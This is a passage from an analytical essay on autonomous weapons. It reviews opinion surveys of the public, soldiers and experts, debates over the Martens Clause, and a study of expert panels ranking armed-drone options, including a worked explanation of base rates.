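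The evidence on time limits is the weakest. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds both gave participants less time and hid the aircraft more heavily, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) that control is meaningful only if people have enough time and enough awareness of the situation. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance, when there is time to think, and letting people adjust the plan at the last minute, when they know more about the scene. This is a reasonable way to design a mission, but it is an argument rather than a measured result. None of these studies establishes how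 many seconds an operator needs, which probably depends on what the operator has to check.

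## Surveys of the public, soldiers and experts

Experiments on supervision can measure how often an operator catches a machine's mistakes, but not how many mistakes people would tolerate, or whether they would accept a machine that chooses whom to attack even if it rarely made one. Researchers and campaigners have surveyed the public about autonomous weapons since at least 2013, and campaigners argue that the results have legal as well as political weight.

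### Public conscience as a source of law

The legal argument relies on the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the preamble to an 1899 Hague convention on land warfare. It is named after Professor von Martens, a Russian delegate who read out the declaration on which it was based. The negotiators knew that their rules did not cover every case, so the clause said that civilians and soldiers would otherwise still be protected by principles drawn from established usage and from "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience" (quoted in Ticehurst, *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, 1997). The Geneva Conventions of 1949 and a 1977 protocol to them contain later versions.

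Human Rights Watch applied the clause to autonomous weapons in *Heed the Call* (2018). No treaty deals specifically with these weapons, so they fall into the kind of gap the clause is meant to fill. The report concluded that states should comply with the clause by banning the weapons in advance, but acknowledged that experts disagree about its legal force.

Sparrow, a philosopher, described three readings of the Martens Clause in a post for the ICRC's law and policy blog (2017). On the narrow reading, which powerful states tend to prefer, the clause only confirms that customary law still binds them, so opinion polls have no legal role. On the moderate reading, public conscience can help lawyers interpret existing treaties but cannot prohibit anything by itself. On the broad reading, which human rights organisations often favour, public conscience is itself a source of law, so using autonomous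 weapons may already be illegal if public conscience condemns them. Sparrow did not choose between the readings, but he noted that the narrow one fits the text poorly.

Even on the broad reading, Sparrow doubted that polls could establish what the public conscience requires. The relevant public is the world's population, which pollsters have no reliable way to sample. Answers change with the wording of the question, and few people know enough about the weapons for their answers to carry much moral weight. Opinion can also shift quickly, which would leave the law uncertain. He was wary of relying on experts instead, because specialists in the ethics of new weapons are often citizens of the countries developing them and have close ties to the armed forces.

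Sparrow therefore distinguished "the conscience of the public", the sum of individual opinions, from "the public conscience", which is what people conclude after an open debate in which they have to give each other reasons. He did not claim that such a debate would condemn autonomous weapons. If he is right, a poll cannot establish what the law is, though it can still test factual claims about opinion, such as that most people find these weapons repugnant.

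### Polls for the campaign against the weapons

The largest polls are those the market research company Ipsos carried out for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Ipsos asked people whether they support or oppose the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems, also described as fully autonomous weapons.

| Poll | Countries | Adults | Oppose | Support | Unsure or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
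| November–December 2018 | 26 | 18,795 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020–January 2021 | 28 | 20,505 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

The 2018 results come from Ipsos's *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019), with the sample size from The Journal. The later poll's results come from Ipsos's *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). In a similar Ipsos study in January 2017, 56% were opposed. Opposition hardly changed between 2018 and 2021, which partly answers Sparrow's worry that opinion is too unstable to guide the law.

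Opinion varied widely by country. In 2018 support was highest in India (50%) and Israel (41%), while opposition was highest in Turkey (78%), South Korea (74%) and Hungary (74%). Living with a military threat does not obviously explain the pattern, since South Korea faces a nuclear-armed neighbour. In the later poll, opponents outnumbered supporters in every country surveyed except India, as The Defense Post reported in *Opposition to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Remains Strong*.

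These figures describe the world's population less well than the number of countries suggests. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that each national sample in the later poll had 500 to 1,000 people, and that the samples represented the general population in only 18 of the 28 countries. The average also gives a small country the same weight as India.

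In a separate YouGov poll for the campaign in 2019, almost three in four respondents across ten European countries wanted their government to work for a treaty banning the weapons, as Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) reported. Only 13% disagreed. Support was 81% in Ireland, 80% in the Netherlands and 72% in Switzerland, and nearly the same among women (74%) as among men (71%), according to Swissinfo's *Poll: most Swiss support ban on killer robots*.

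The campaign paid for these polls and had an interest in the results, but academics without that interest have also found more opposition than support. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, surveyed Americans in 2013 to check whether revulsion at the weapons was as widespread as Human Rights Watch had claimed. A majority opposed them, and people who were unsure tended to favour caution.

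In 2015, the Open Roboethics initiative ran an online poll comparing autonomous weapons with remotely operated ones, the most likely alternative. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, reports that 71% of respondents would rather their own country used remotely operated weapons than autonomous ones. When asked which they would rather be attacked by, a smaller majority (60%) also chose remotely operated weapons. Verdiesen considers the poll too limited to support substantive conclusions.

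### Whether the question decides the answer

In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz tested how much Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons depends on circumstances. Among respondents given no context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Others read descriptions that varied whether the weapons would protect American troops and whether they were more effective than the alternatives. Support was 61% when the weapons protected troops and worked better, compared with 41% when they were for offensive use and worked no better, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*.

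In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, Horowitz (2016) wanted to know how public opinion on autonomous weapons might respond to political arguments. Few people have thought about these weapons, so their first answer may not reflect a settled view, and governments and campaigners will influence what they think later. He concluded that it was too early to claim that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience, and that anyone claiming to speak for humanity, on either side, should have to meet a high standard.

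Carpenter's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, made three objections:

1. Asking people to assume that a weapon is useful leads them towards an answer. Researchers should ask a neutral question and then let people explain their answer in their own words.
2. The experiment offered benefits but no drawbacks. Carpenter's earlier respondents had worried about civilian deaths, malfunctions and more frequent wars, and none of the descriptions mentioned these.
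3. Conscience concerns what is right, not what is useful. An experiment that emphasises military benefits measures when people will set their moral concerns aside.

Horowitz replied that he was measuring only whether context changes opinion, not the public conscience. He had told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He did not describe them as worse because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed to begin with, and he expected such a description to increase opposition. He added that open-ended questions also have problems, since people often struggle to put moral attitudes into words and may object to weapons in general rather than to autonomy.

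Both have a point. The experiment shows that a government could probably win considerable support by presenting the weapons as effective and protective, especially if nobody challenged it, but not how people would respond after hearing the other side. Carpenter also argues that 50% of respondents stayed opposed even when they read that the weapons were necessary and effective. That figure cannot describe the most favourable version, in which 61% supported the weapons.

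Her third objection separates usefulness from morality too sharply. Saving soldiers' lives is a moral reason as well as a military one, and someone who approves of a weapon only if it saves lives may be applying the same principle in every version of the question. Their answer would then change because the assumed facts changed, not because their conscience is weak. Someone who believes that no machine should ever decide to kill, however, should give the same answer in every version. Support was 20 percentage points higher in one version than in another, which suggests that many Americans do not hold that absolute view, or do not hold it firmly.

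Changing the weapon's name seems to matter much less than changing its stated benefits. Carpenter found that support for a ban campaign was the same whether the weapons were called "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons", although critics accuse campaigners of using the first phrase to frighten people. Kevin Young and Carpenter tested this again with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and published the results in 2018. They explain on the politics site Good Authority that they varied both the label and the order of the questions. Half the respondents were asked which science-fiction films and series they had seen, then about the weapons. The other half were asked about the weapons first.

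Neither the label nor the reminder of science fiction had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter infer that Americans are worried about the weapons themselves, not the name. The experiment supports their conclusion about the name, but it cannot rule out small effects or separate the influence of films from whatever draws some people to watch them.

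### Opinion in 2026

A survey from early 2026 gives a more detailed picture because it asked about several military uses of AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, used an Ipsos survey of 9,000 internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six uses from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". These are the average ratings in four of the countries:

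| Use of AI | Germany | France | UK | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.19 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.94 | 5.10 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.71 | 5.14 |
| Identifying potential targets for future air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 | 5.04 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 | 4.93 |
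| Defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 | 4.65 |

The autonomous defence system received the lowest rating in all nine countries, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom. On average, people in the other eight countries were mildly accepting of it. Different wording may explain why the campaign's earlier polls found 61% opposition. The question in those polls was about "lethal autonomous weapons systems", while the 2026 item described a defence system attacking enemy units and did not mention civilians. Opinion may also have changed since 2021, but we cannot tell from answers to different questions.

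The same respondents strongly endorsed the principle that the defence system seems to violate. Their agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control averaged 6.17 out of 7 in Germany, 6.12 in France, 6.13 in the United Kingdom and 6.14 in Italy. Some may have imagined the system shooting at missiles or empty vehicles. Others may accept the principle in general but make an exception for defence. A negotiator could claim public backing for either a total ban or a permissive rule by quoting only one of the two results.

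About a quarter of respondents in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, and a third in France, did not rate the particular system, for which "cannot assess" was an option. Between 6% and 10% gave no answer about the principle that a human should be in control. People seem much surer of this principle than of what it implies for an actual weapon.

Jungherr and colleagues also examined which attitudes go with support. Respondents who rated the benefits of AI for society one point higher rated the six military uses 0.45 points higher on average, with other attitudes held equal. Those who were one point more willing to accept military force rated them 0.17 points higher. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to the overall rating. It did go with lower ratings of the autonomous defence system, but a favourable view of AI predicted those ratings about four times as strongly.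 Jungherr and colleagues conclude that people judge most military AI much as they judge AI in general.

One result makes that conclusion less certain. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less supportive of its military use, but they were more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents fear AI and therefore want their own country to have it before its enemies do. Another possible explanation is that some people give high scores to almost any statement. This would make support appear to rise with both perceived benefits and perceived risks, and it could hide a real link between moral opposition and lower support. Ipsos removed people who gave the same answer throughout, but that would not exclude milder cases.

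Support differed less between countries than their politics might suggest. About 5% of the variation was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. A delegation in Geneva that claims to represent its nation's values therefore speaks for citizens who disagree with each other about as much as people across the whole sample do.

Americans appear warier when asked about AI choosing targets. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, in which a slight majority opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. In the nine-country survey, the average American rating for identifying potential targets was above the midpoint. The wording may explain some of the difference, because "select" sounds more final than "identify". Timing may also matter, because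 Quinnipiac polled after reports that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's AI in operations in Venezuela and Iran. Both questions could describe decision support, so neither result measures opinion on autonomous weapons.

### Soldiers and specialists

Carpenter (2013), in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, found that military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military opposed these weapons more strongly than the general public did, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. Leaving decisions about weapons to the military, as opponents of the campaign sometimes argue we should, would therefore not necessarily favour autonomous weapons.

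The finding is surprising because soldiers have the most to gain from machines that take their place in danger. A possible explanation is that they know more about how equipment fails, or expect to be near it when it does. But active-duty troops make up less than 1% of American adults, so a survey of the general public is likely to include only a handful of them. The result is also from 2013, long before the drone war in Ukraine, so it is not good evidence of what American soldiers think now.

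Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum made a more direct comparison in 2019 by asking Dutch military personnel and civilians about a scenario with a human-operated drone and one with an autonomous weapon. After reviewing the literature, running a short exploratory survey and interviewing experts, they chose nine topics: blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety. They found common ground between military and civilian respondents on dignity and anxiety.

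Comparing two scenarios is better than asking about autonomous weapons alone because it helps separate objections to autonomy from objections to killing by drone. But not all nine topics are values. Anxiety, for instance, is a reaction that could reflect several values, including safety and control. Two people who are equally anxious about a weapon can want different rules if one fears it might kill civilians and the other fears it might attack its own side. Agreement among Dutch respondents also may not extend to people in countries at war.

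Specialists have an influence on the debate out of proportion to their number, because they write the software, advise delegations and choose survey questions. The ten Pentagon officials who answered the Government Accountability Office were asked about risks and monitoring in their own projects, not about which weapons they would accept, so their doubts about oversight reveal little about the values of developers in general. Sparrow's warning about experts also applies, since the people who know the weapons best often work for the organisations that want them.

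### Where groups agree and differ on values

Human dignity, or the related idea that machines should not kill, has the broadest support. Amnesty International (2019) reported that 66% of opponents in the 2018 Ipsos poll were concerned that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". Since 61% of respondents opposed the weapons, that is about 40% of everyone polled. The Dutch survey suggests that soldiers and civilians can share this concern, and the 2026 survey found strong agreement with a similar principle. That agreement alone does not support a ban, as the mild acceptance of the autonomous defence system shows.

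The next most common objection in the 2018 poll was that the weapons would be "unaccountable", which 54% of opponents, or about a third of all respondents, said. It is unclear whether soldiers and civilians mean the same thing by this. A civilian might want someone to be punished after a wrongful strike, while an operator might worry about being punished. Verdiesen found little empirical research on how the public and the military see responsibility and accountability for these weapons, although academics often debate both.

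The safety of a country's own soldiers is the value that most clearly counts in favour of autonomous weapons. In open-ended answers to Carpenter's survey, the vast majority of supporters said they wanted to protect their own forces, not foreign civilians. Horowitz's respondents also became more supportive when the weapons protected American troops. However, military respondents in Carpenter's survey were more opposed than everyone else, so the soldiers supporters hoped to protect did not seem to want this protection.

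Some people who weigh civilian safety heavily reach a different conclusion from most opponents of autonomous weapons. In a 2024 online study in Japan by Arai and Matsumoto, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, respondents cared more about avoiding civilian casualties than military ones, but had no significant preference for remotely controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones. Such people may care more about how many civilians a weapon kills than about whether a human decided on each attack, so better evidence on accuracy could change their minds.

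In the 2026 survey, people who thought that war is sometimes necessary and that their country needs a strong military were more accepting of military AI. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive. People who see the weapons as part of national defence may share opponents' concern for dignity but give it less weight when they feel threatened.

### What the surveys leave out

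Most respondents are judging something they know little about. In a September 2026 poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about their military's use of AI in the war with Iran, according to Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026). Familiarity with a weapon such as the Harpy is probably lower still, since that war was prominent and fought by their own country. People don't need to understand the engineering to have a legitimate opinion about whether machines should kill, but their lack of knowledge matters more when they judge how often the weapons make mistakes or whether an operator could stop them in time.

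The surveys largely leave out the people most likely to be attacked. The nine-country survey did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, as Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge. The Ipsos polls included Israel, but an Israeli sample does not represent Palestinians in Gaza. Online panels also miss people without internet access, a group that tends to grow in wartime. Surveying a population under attack is difficult and sometimes dangerous, but leaving it out biases the results in an unknown direction. People under bombardment might reject the weapons more strongly, or want them for their own defence.

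Larger samples would not fully solve this problem, because a majority can approve of a risk that falls on somebody else. If 80% of a country's citizens accepted a weapon that their army would use only abroad, the survey would still not include the views of the people the weapon could harm.

Survey questions are also much simpler than the choices that negotiators face. A ship's missile-defence gun and a munition that hunts people carrying rifles are both autonomous weapons, and a respondent asked about "lethal autonomous weapons systems" could have either in mind. A yes or no answer also does not show whether the respondent would accept the weapon under the conditions that states have been drafting, such as a time limit, a smaller area of operation or a supervisor who can stop it.

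Finally, respondents answer alone, without hearing from a soldier who has supervised an automated weapon, a lawyer who has investigated an air strike or a civilian who survived one. A rating of 4 on a seven-point scale may come from someone who has never considered the question or from someone who sees strong reasons on both sides. For her thesis, Verdiesen combined a questionnaire with discussion, asking experts to rank several options for an autonomous weapon, discuss the values involved and then rank the options again.

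## Expert panels that deliberate about values

In November 2021, two panels of specialists ranked options for what an armed drone should do when it detects gunmen near a team of soldiers. They then discussed the values at stake and ranked the options again. Verdiesen and Dignum (2022), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, used the panels to find out which values the specialists considered relevant and whether discussing those values would change which options they found acceptable.

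### Why discuss values instead of solutions

People who argue about solutions tend to defend the one they came with. Suppose an officer wants a drone that fires as soon as it detects a gunman, and a campaigner wants to ban it. One of them has to lose a debate about the ban. If they instead discuss what each is trying to protect, the officer may mention the lives of the soldiers on the road, and the campaigner may mention a farmer whom the drone could mistake for a fighter. Each can accept that the other's concern is legitimate without changing sides, and they may think of an option neither had proposed, such as a drone that only warns the soldiers to take cover.

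The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer described this kind of agreement in 2006 as meta-consensus. In a normative meta-consensus, people accept that the values in dispute are all legitimate, even though they rank them differently. They don't have to support the same decision, as they would in an ordinary consensus. That would help negotiators who have to write one rule for several purposes, but it would not necessarily produce the rule. A campaigner who believes machines must never decide to kill can fully accept that soldiers' lives matter and still reject every version of the officer's drone.

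A discussion can also go badly, for example if the highest-ranking person in the room does most of the talking. In 2009, the political scientist James Fishkin set out five conditions for legitimate deliberation:

1. Information: all participants receive accurate and relevant data.
2. Substantive balance: they compare positions by the evidence for each.
3. Diversity: they consider all the major positions that the public holds on the matter.
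4. Conscientiousness: they sincerely weigh all the arguments.
5. Equal consideration: they judge a view by the evidence for it, whoever puts it forward.

A good poll can include more diverse views than a small panel because it can sample a whole population, but it does worse on Fishkin's other conditions. His list is also a reasonable description of the open debate that Sparrow thought necessary before anyone could speak of a public conscience.

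### How the process works

The panels followed a procedure that Klara Pigmans developed in her 2020 doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology. It draws on the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts answer repeated rounds of questions until they reach a consensus. In Pigmans's version, the participants talk directly to understand each other's positions, whether or not they end up agreeing. The process has six phases and eight steps.

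| Phase | Steps |
|---|---|
| Preparation | The organiser explains the topic. With an independent facilitator, the participants (1) formulate the options and (2) list arguments about them |
| Measuring | (3) Each participant ranks the options |
| Common language | (4) The participants name the values behind their preferences |
| Mutual understanding | (5) They discuss those values |
| Rapprochement | (6) They rank the options again and (7) compare the two rankings |
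| Evaluation | (8) They consider how the process affected them |

A Borda count combines the individual rankings. Each option gets 1 point when somebody ranks it first, 2 points for second place and so on, and the option with the lowest total is the most acceptable to the group. Here is an invented example with five people and three options:

| Participant | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
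| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **9** | **10** | **11** |

The group's order is X, Y, Z. Two people rank X first and two rank Y first, but X does better overall because only one person ranks it last. The count therefore favours options most people can tolerate, which is useful when a group has to abide by the result.

Suppose participant 3 moves Z above Y after a discussion. Y's total rises to 11 and Z's falls to 10, so the group's order becomes X, Z, Y, even though the other four participants have not changed their rankings. When two options have similar totals, one person can reverse their order by changing a ranking.

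The count also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who considers Z slightly worse than Y and someone who considers Z murder both give it 3 points. This omission is serious because some people's objections to autonomous weapons are absolute.

Pigmans, Dignum and Neelke Doorn had already tried the process with ordinary citizens at a large summit in Rotterdam in July 2017. Verdiesen and Dignum chose it partly because of that test and partly because they thought it met Fishkin's conditions. But a procedure can only make these conditions possible, not guarantee them, since diversity, for instance, depends on whom the organiser invites.

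### The drone and the road-clearing team

Verdiesen and Dignum invited 33 people with experience or knowledge of autonomous systems. Fourteen took part, six in one session and eight in the other. The sessions took place online because of the pandemic, and this also made it easier for people in other countries to join. One participant had not filled in the first questionnaire before the session, and another completed the second before the discussion, which left 12 usable results. Based on the reported percentages, those 12 came from four researchers, three people from the Dutch defence ministry, two policymakers, two people from industry and one from a non-governmental organisation.

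In the scenario, a drone protects soldiers who are clearing homemade bombs from a road. It carries air-to-ground missiles, flies by itself, and has software for recognising faces, people, weapons and explosives. It detects movement behind a large rock near a narrow part of the road, 300 metres from the soldiers. The participants considered six options:

| Option | What the drone identifies | What it does |
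|---|---|---|
| A | Weapons aimed at the soldiers, using image recognition | Warns the soldiers and does nothing else |
| B | The same as A | Asks permission to attack |
| C | The same as A | Attacks automatically |
| D | Three people aiming weapons at the soldiers, all of whom facial recognition identifies "with a confidence of 99%" as members of an opposing group | Attacks automatically |
| E | The same as D | Shares the identification with the commander and asks permission to attack |
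| F | None of the options is acceptable | |

Only C and D make the drone an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. In A, B and E, a person decides whether to attack.

Participants received the first questionnaire three days before the session. They wrote down one advantage and one disadvantage of each option, then ranked all six. The advantages they mentioned most were early warning, the soldiers' safety and a quick response. The disadvantages included a late response, automation bias, mistaken identification and the dehumanisation of the target. During the session, participants filled in a second questionnaire about which values were relevant to each option and whether the option threatened or promoted them. They then discussed the values, ranked the options again, discussed the rankings and evaluated the process.

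### What changed and what stayed the same

Before the discussion, the panels' combined order from most to least acceptable was A, B, E, C, D, F. Afterwards, the only difference was that C and D, the two options in which the drone attacks by itself, had changed places.

In both rounds, the panels ranked every option in which a person decides above both options in which the drone decides, even though the scenario gives a strong reason to act quickly because somebody is already aiming at the soldiers. Verdiesen and Dignum report that the drone that only gave a warning was also the option participants trusted most. One participant thought that AI could make fewer errors than people, as with self-driving vehicles, but a military participant said that the armed forces needed to understand a mission's strategy and context, and to think harder about which technology to use in which context.

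E adds facial recognition and the 99% figure to B, and D adds them to C. Before the discussion, the panels preferred the version without them in both cases. Afterwards, they still preferred B to E but now preferred D to C. One possible explanation is that facial recognition helps less when a commander will check the target anyway, and it creates problems of its own, such as the commander trusting the 99% figure too much. When nobody checks, it might at least add another test before the missile is fired. Participants would have to give separate reasons for each ranking to show whether any of them thought this way.

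F's last place is hard to interpret. It may mean that most participants could accept at least one option, which is unsurprising when one is a drone that only gives a warning. It does not mean that they accepted C or D. Asking participants whether each option was acceptable would have separated those who merely disliked automatic attack from those who would forbid it.

### The values the panels chose

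The second questionnaire listed 16 values, which Verdiesen and Dignum had taken from the 2019 survey of Dutch soldiers and civilians and from a pilot with eight researchers. The participants considered eight of the values particularly relevant: safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability. The other eight were fairness, suffering, harm, human dignity, privacy, trust, blame and robustness.

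Human dignity is surprisingly absent, given that the related idea that machines should not kill has the broadest support in surveys of the public. The specialists were aware of the concern, since they listed dehumanisation of the target as a disadvantage. They may have thought less about dignity because the people behind the rock in the scenario were about to shoot. Specialists may also turn moral objections into technical ones that they know how to work on, such as poor reliability.

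Trust was not among the eight either, but Verdiesen and Dignum conclude from the conversation at the end of the sessions that trust in the weapon's decisions is crucial. This is plausible, though for rule-making it is more useful to ask what would justify that trust. A soldier can trust an unreliable weapon, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that this is a real danger.

At the end, participants named values they found missing from the list: distinction, necessity, precaution, human autonomy, accuracy, human competences, the relationship between humans and robots, the mental and emotional health of the troops, usability and security. It is odd that the list included proportionality but not distinction and precaution, the legal duties that go with it. The participants' ability to correct this is an advantage over a survey with fixed answers, but the correction came too late to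 influence the second ranking.

Meaningful human control is also difficult to use as a value, because choosing it from a list doesn't specify how much control is enough. Two people who chose it could disagree about whether a commander who approves option B after a two-second glance has enough control.

### What "99% confidence" means

The participants' jobs influenced how they read the scenario. Military participants judged it by the rules of engagement and by whether the people behind the rock showed hostile intent. A policymaker wanted the drone to provide proper information that the commander could review. A scientist saw the values as part of the design process. Another participant was very uncomfortable with the image recognition, which seemed to them like "big brother".

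The participants disagreed most clearly about the 99% figure. Military participants without computer vision expertise thought it made the system more reliable. A computer vision expert considered 99% too uncertain and saw no improvement, because the figure made the system harder to understand.

One good reason for the expert's caution is the base rate, the share of fighters among the people the software examines. If a drone scans 1,000 people, 10 of whom are fighters, and its software recognises 99% of fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 10 fighters and about 10 people who are not fighters.

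1. Of the 10 fighters, it flags 99%, or about 10.
2. Of the 990 other people, it flags 1%, which is also about 10.
3. It therefore flags about 20 people, and half of them are not fighters.

If 500 of the 1,000 people were fighters, the same software would flag 495 fighters and 5 others, so 99% of its matches would be correct. The software is equally good in both cases, and only the share of fighters has changed. A commander who takes "99%" to mean that 99 out of 100 matches are correct would be right in the second case but badly wrong in the first.

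The drone has also detected the people behind the rock aiming weapons at soldiers, which makes them much more likely to be fighters than a random sample of the population. The military participants' confidence was therefore not unreasonable, but it depends on the drone identifying the weapons correctly. If the camera has misclassified farm tools as rifles, the people are probably farmers, and the low base rate applies again.

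The scenario also doesn't specify what the 99% refers to. It could be the software's own estimate, which is only useful if tests have shown that matches with that score are right 99% of the time. It could apply to each person or to all three together. If it applies to each person and the errors are independent, the chance that all three identifications are correct is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%.

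This disagreement was at least partly about facts. The soldiers and the computer scientist may have cared equally about reliability but drawn different conclusions from the same number. Talking about values can reveal such a misunderstanding, but to clear it up, a facilitator has to explain what the number means, as Fishkin's first condition requires. Otherwise the group may treat the misunderstanding as a difference in values and look for a compromise between a correct reading and a mistaken one.

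### Whether the discussion changed the ranking

Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that discussing values changes which options people find acceptable. Some participants said they had deliberately changed their order of the options, but most said they had not, or had not meant to. Since the group's order changed anyway, Verdiesen and Dignum infer that some people changed theirs unconsciously.

The inference is weak because the participants who changed their rankings on purpose could have caused the swap by themselves. C and D were next to each other, and if C was ahead by a single point, one person exchanging the two would have reversed them, as in the invented example. A larger gap would have required more people or bigger moves, but the group's order alone does not show how large the gap was. Comparing each person's two rankings with what that person said about them would be a better test of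 unconscious change. This was possible because personal codes linked the two questionnaires.

Even if several people did change their rankings, the discussion may not have been the reason. No control group ranked the options twice without a discussion. Participants had up to three days to think between the first ranking and the session, and they reread the scenario and filled in the questionnaire about values before anyone spoke. Any of these could have changed a close judgement between two options that few people liked. The participant who completed the second questionnaire before the discussion was the closest thing to a control, but one person would have been too few to show whether the discussion changed the rankings.

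The layout of the questionnaire may also have influenced the result. The version in the appendix to Verdiesen's thesis lists the options for ranking in the order A, B, E, D, C, F in both rounds, which is the same order in which the panels finally ranked them. If participants saw the list in this order, anyone who submitted it unchanged would have pushed the group towards that result, and people may be more inclined to do so in the second round. The printed version may differ from what participants saw on their screens. Showing each participant the options in a random order would have ruled out this effect.

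A stronger test would assign people at random to three groups. One would discuss values, another would debate the options, and the third would rank the options twice without discussion. Comparing the first two groups matters most, since the case for value deliberation is that it works better than an ordinary debate about solutions.

Researchers could also measure whether the process helps participants understand each other, as it is supposed to. An officer and a campaigner could come to understand each other better without either changing how they rank the options. Researchers could ask each of them to explain the other's position before and after the process, and let the other judge how accurate the explanation was.

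### Who wrote the options and who was absent

In Pigmans's process, the participants formulate the options together, but here they received a finished list. Verdiesen explains that the primary researcher wrote the options from her own military and technical knowledge, discussed them with a second researcher and tested them in the pilot. Verdiesen and Dignum acknowledge that the fixed list prevented participants from adding alternatives and may have led them to interpret the options differently.

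The most important missing option is a drone that will attack unless a supervisor stops it. This "on the loop" arrangement lies between B, in which the drone attacks only with permission, and C, in which nobody is asked. Many disputes about human control concern this arrangement, but the panels' rankings provide no evidence about it. Participants might also have suggested that the drone fire only if the gunmen do, or that it warn the soldiers and wait while they withdraw.

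With a Borda count, leaving out an option can change the order of the others. If one participant places a new option between C and D, the gap between C and D on that person's list grows from one point to two. If the totals for C and D are close, this can reverse their order even though nobody has changed their mind about either.

The scenario does not mention civilians. A missile fired at the rock could kill a family in a passing car, or the people behind the rock could be villagers guarding their land. Proportionality, which the panels chose as relevant, is almost impossible to judge without knowing who else is nearby. Adding a house beside the road to the scenario might have changed the ranking more than an hour of discussion did.

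Verdiesen and Dignum selected participants for their knowledge of autonomous systems and did not recruit anybody as a civilian who lives where such weapons operate. Five of the 14 had seen war or been in a conflict zone, but a soldier or researcher with that experience does not necessarily know what it is like to raise children under armed drones. The panel had one participant from a non-governmental organisation, so it was not very diverse by Fishkin's standard, which refers to positions that the public holds.

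The 19 people who did not take part may also have differed from those who did. Some people refuse to work on weapons at all. Verdiesen simulated the oversight method with an unarmed surveillance drone because some of the researchers involved were uncomfortable with a weapon scenario. If opponents of a weapon are more likely to decline an invitation to rank ways of using it, a panel will look more accepting of the weapon than the field it comes from.

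Verdiesen's research used value sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology from the start. In *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, Cenci and Cawthorne (2020) object that the method does not specify how to choose the values or whose they should be. They cite a review by Winkler and Spiekermann which found that many such projects had identified their stakeholders poorly. When that happens, designers and funders choose the values on everyone's behalf or take them from a ready-made list of supposedly universal ones. Cenci and Cawthorne would have the people concerned choose the values through public reasoning, an approach based on the work of the economist Amartya Sen.

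Their own example is a drone that carried medical supplies and blood samples between a city and a remote village in the Peruvian Amazon. Patients in the village and the drone's operators want largely the same thing, so it is fairly easy to imagine them designing it together. An armed drone, however, may kill the people beneath it. Some of them could not safely join a discussion with the army that flies it, and an enemy fighter would want to make it less effective. Including affected civilians would probably require a separate panel run by someone they trust.

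Some choices should also not be left to a panel. The principle of distinction, for example, would legally bind an army even if every participant ranked it last. Cenci and Cawthorne's objection to fixed lists is therefore more convincing for values that the law leaves open, such as how much explanation a commander should receive, than for protections meant to hold even when a majority opposes them.

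### Small panels and deep disagreements

Verdiesen and Dignum defend their small sample with the idea of information power. Qualitative researchers use this idea to argue that a study needs fewer participants when it has a narrow aim, participants who know the subject well, support from established theory, good conversation and an analysis that concentrates on one case. Verdiesen and Dignum believe their panels met all these conditions, and they add that few people have the necessary technical or military knowledge.

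Information power is a good defence of the panels' findings about reasons, since one computer-vision expert was enough to show that soldiers and engineers can read "99%" in opposite ways. But twelve people are far too few to establish how common each view is, and information power does not show that the discussion caused the change in ranking.

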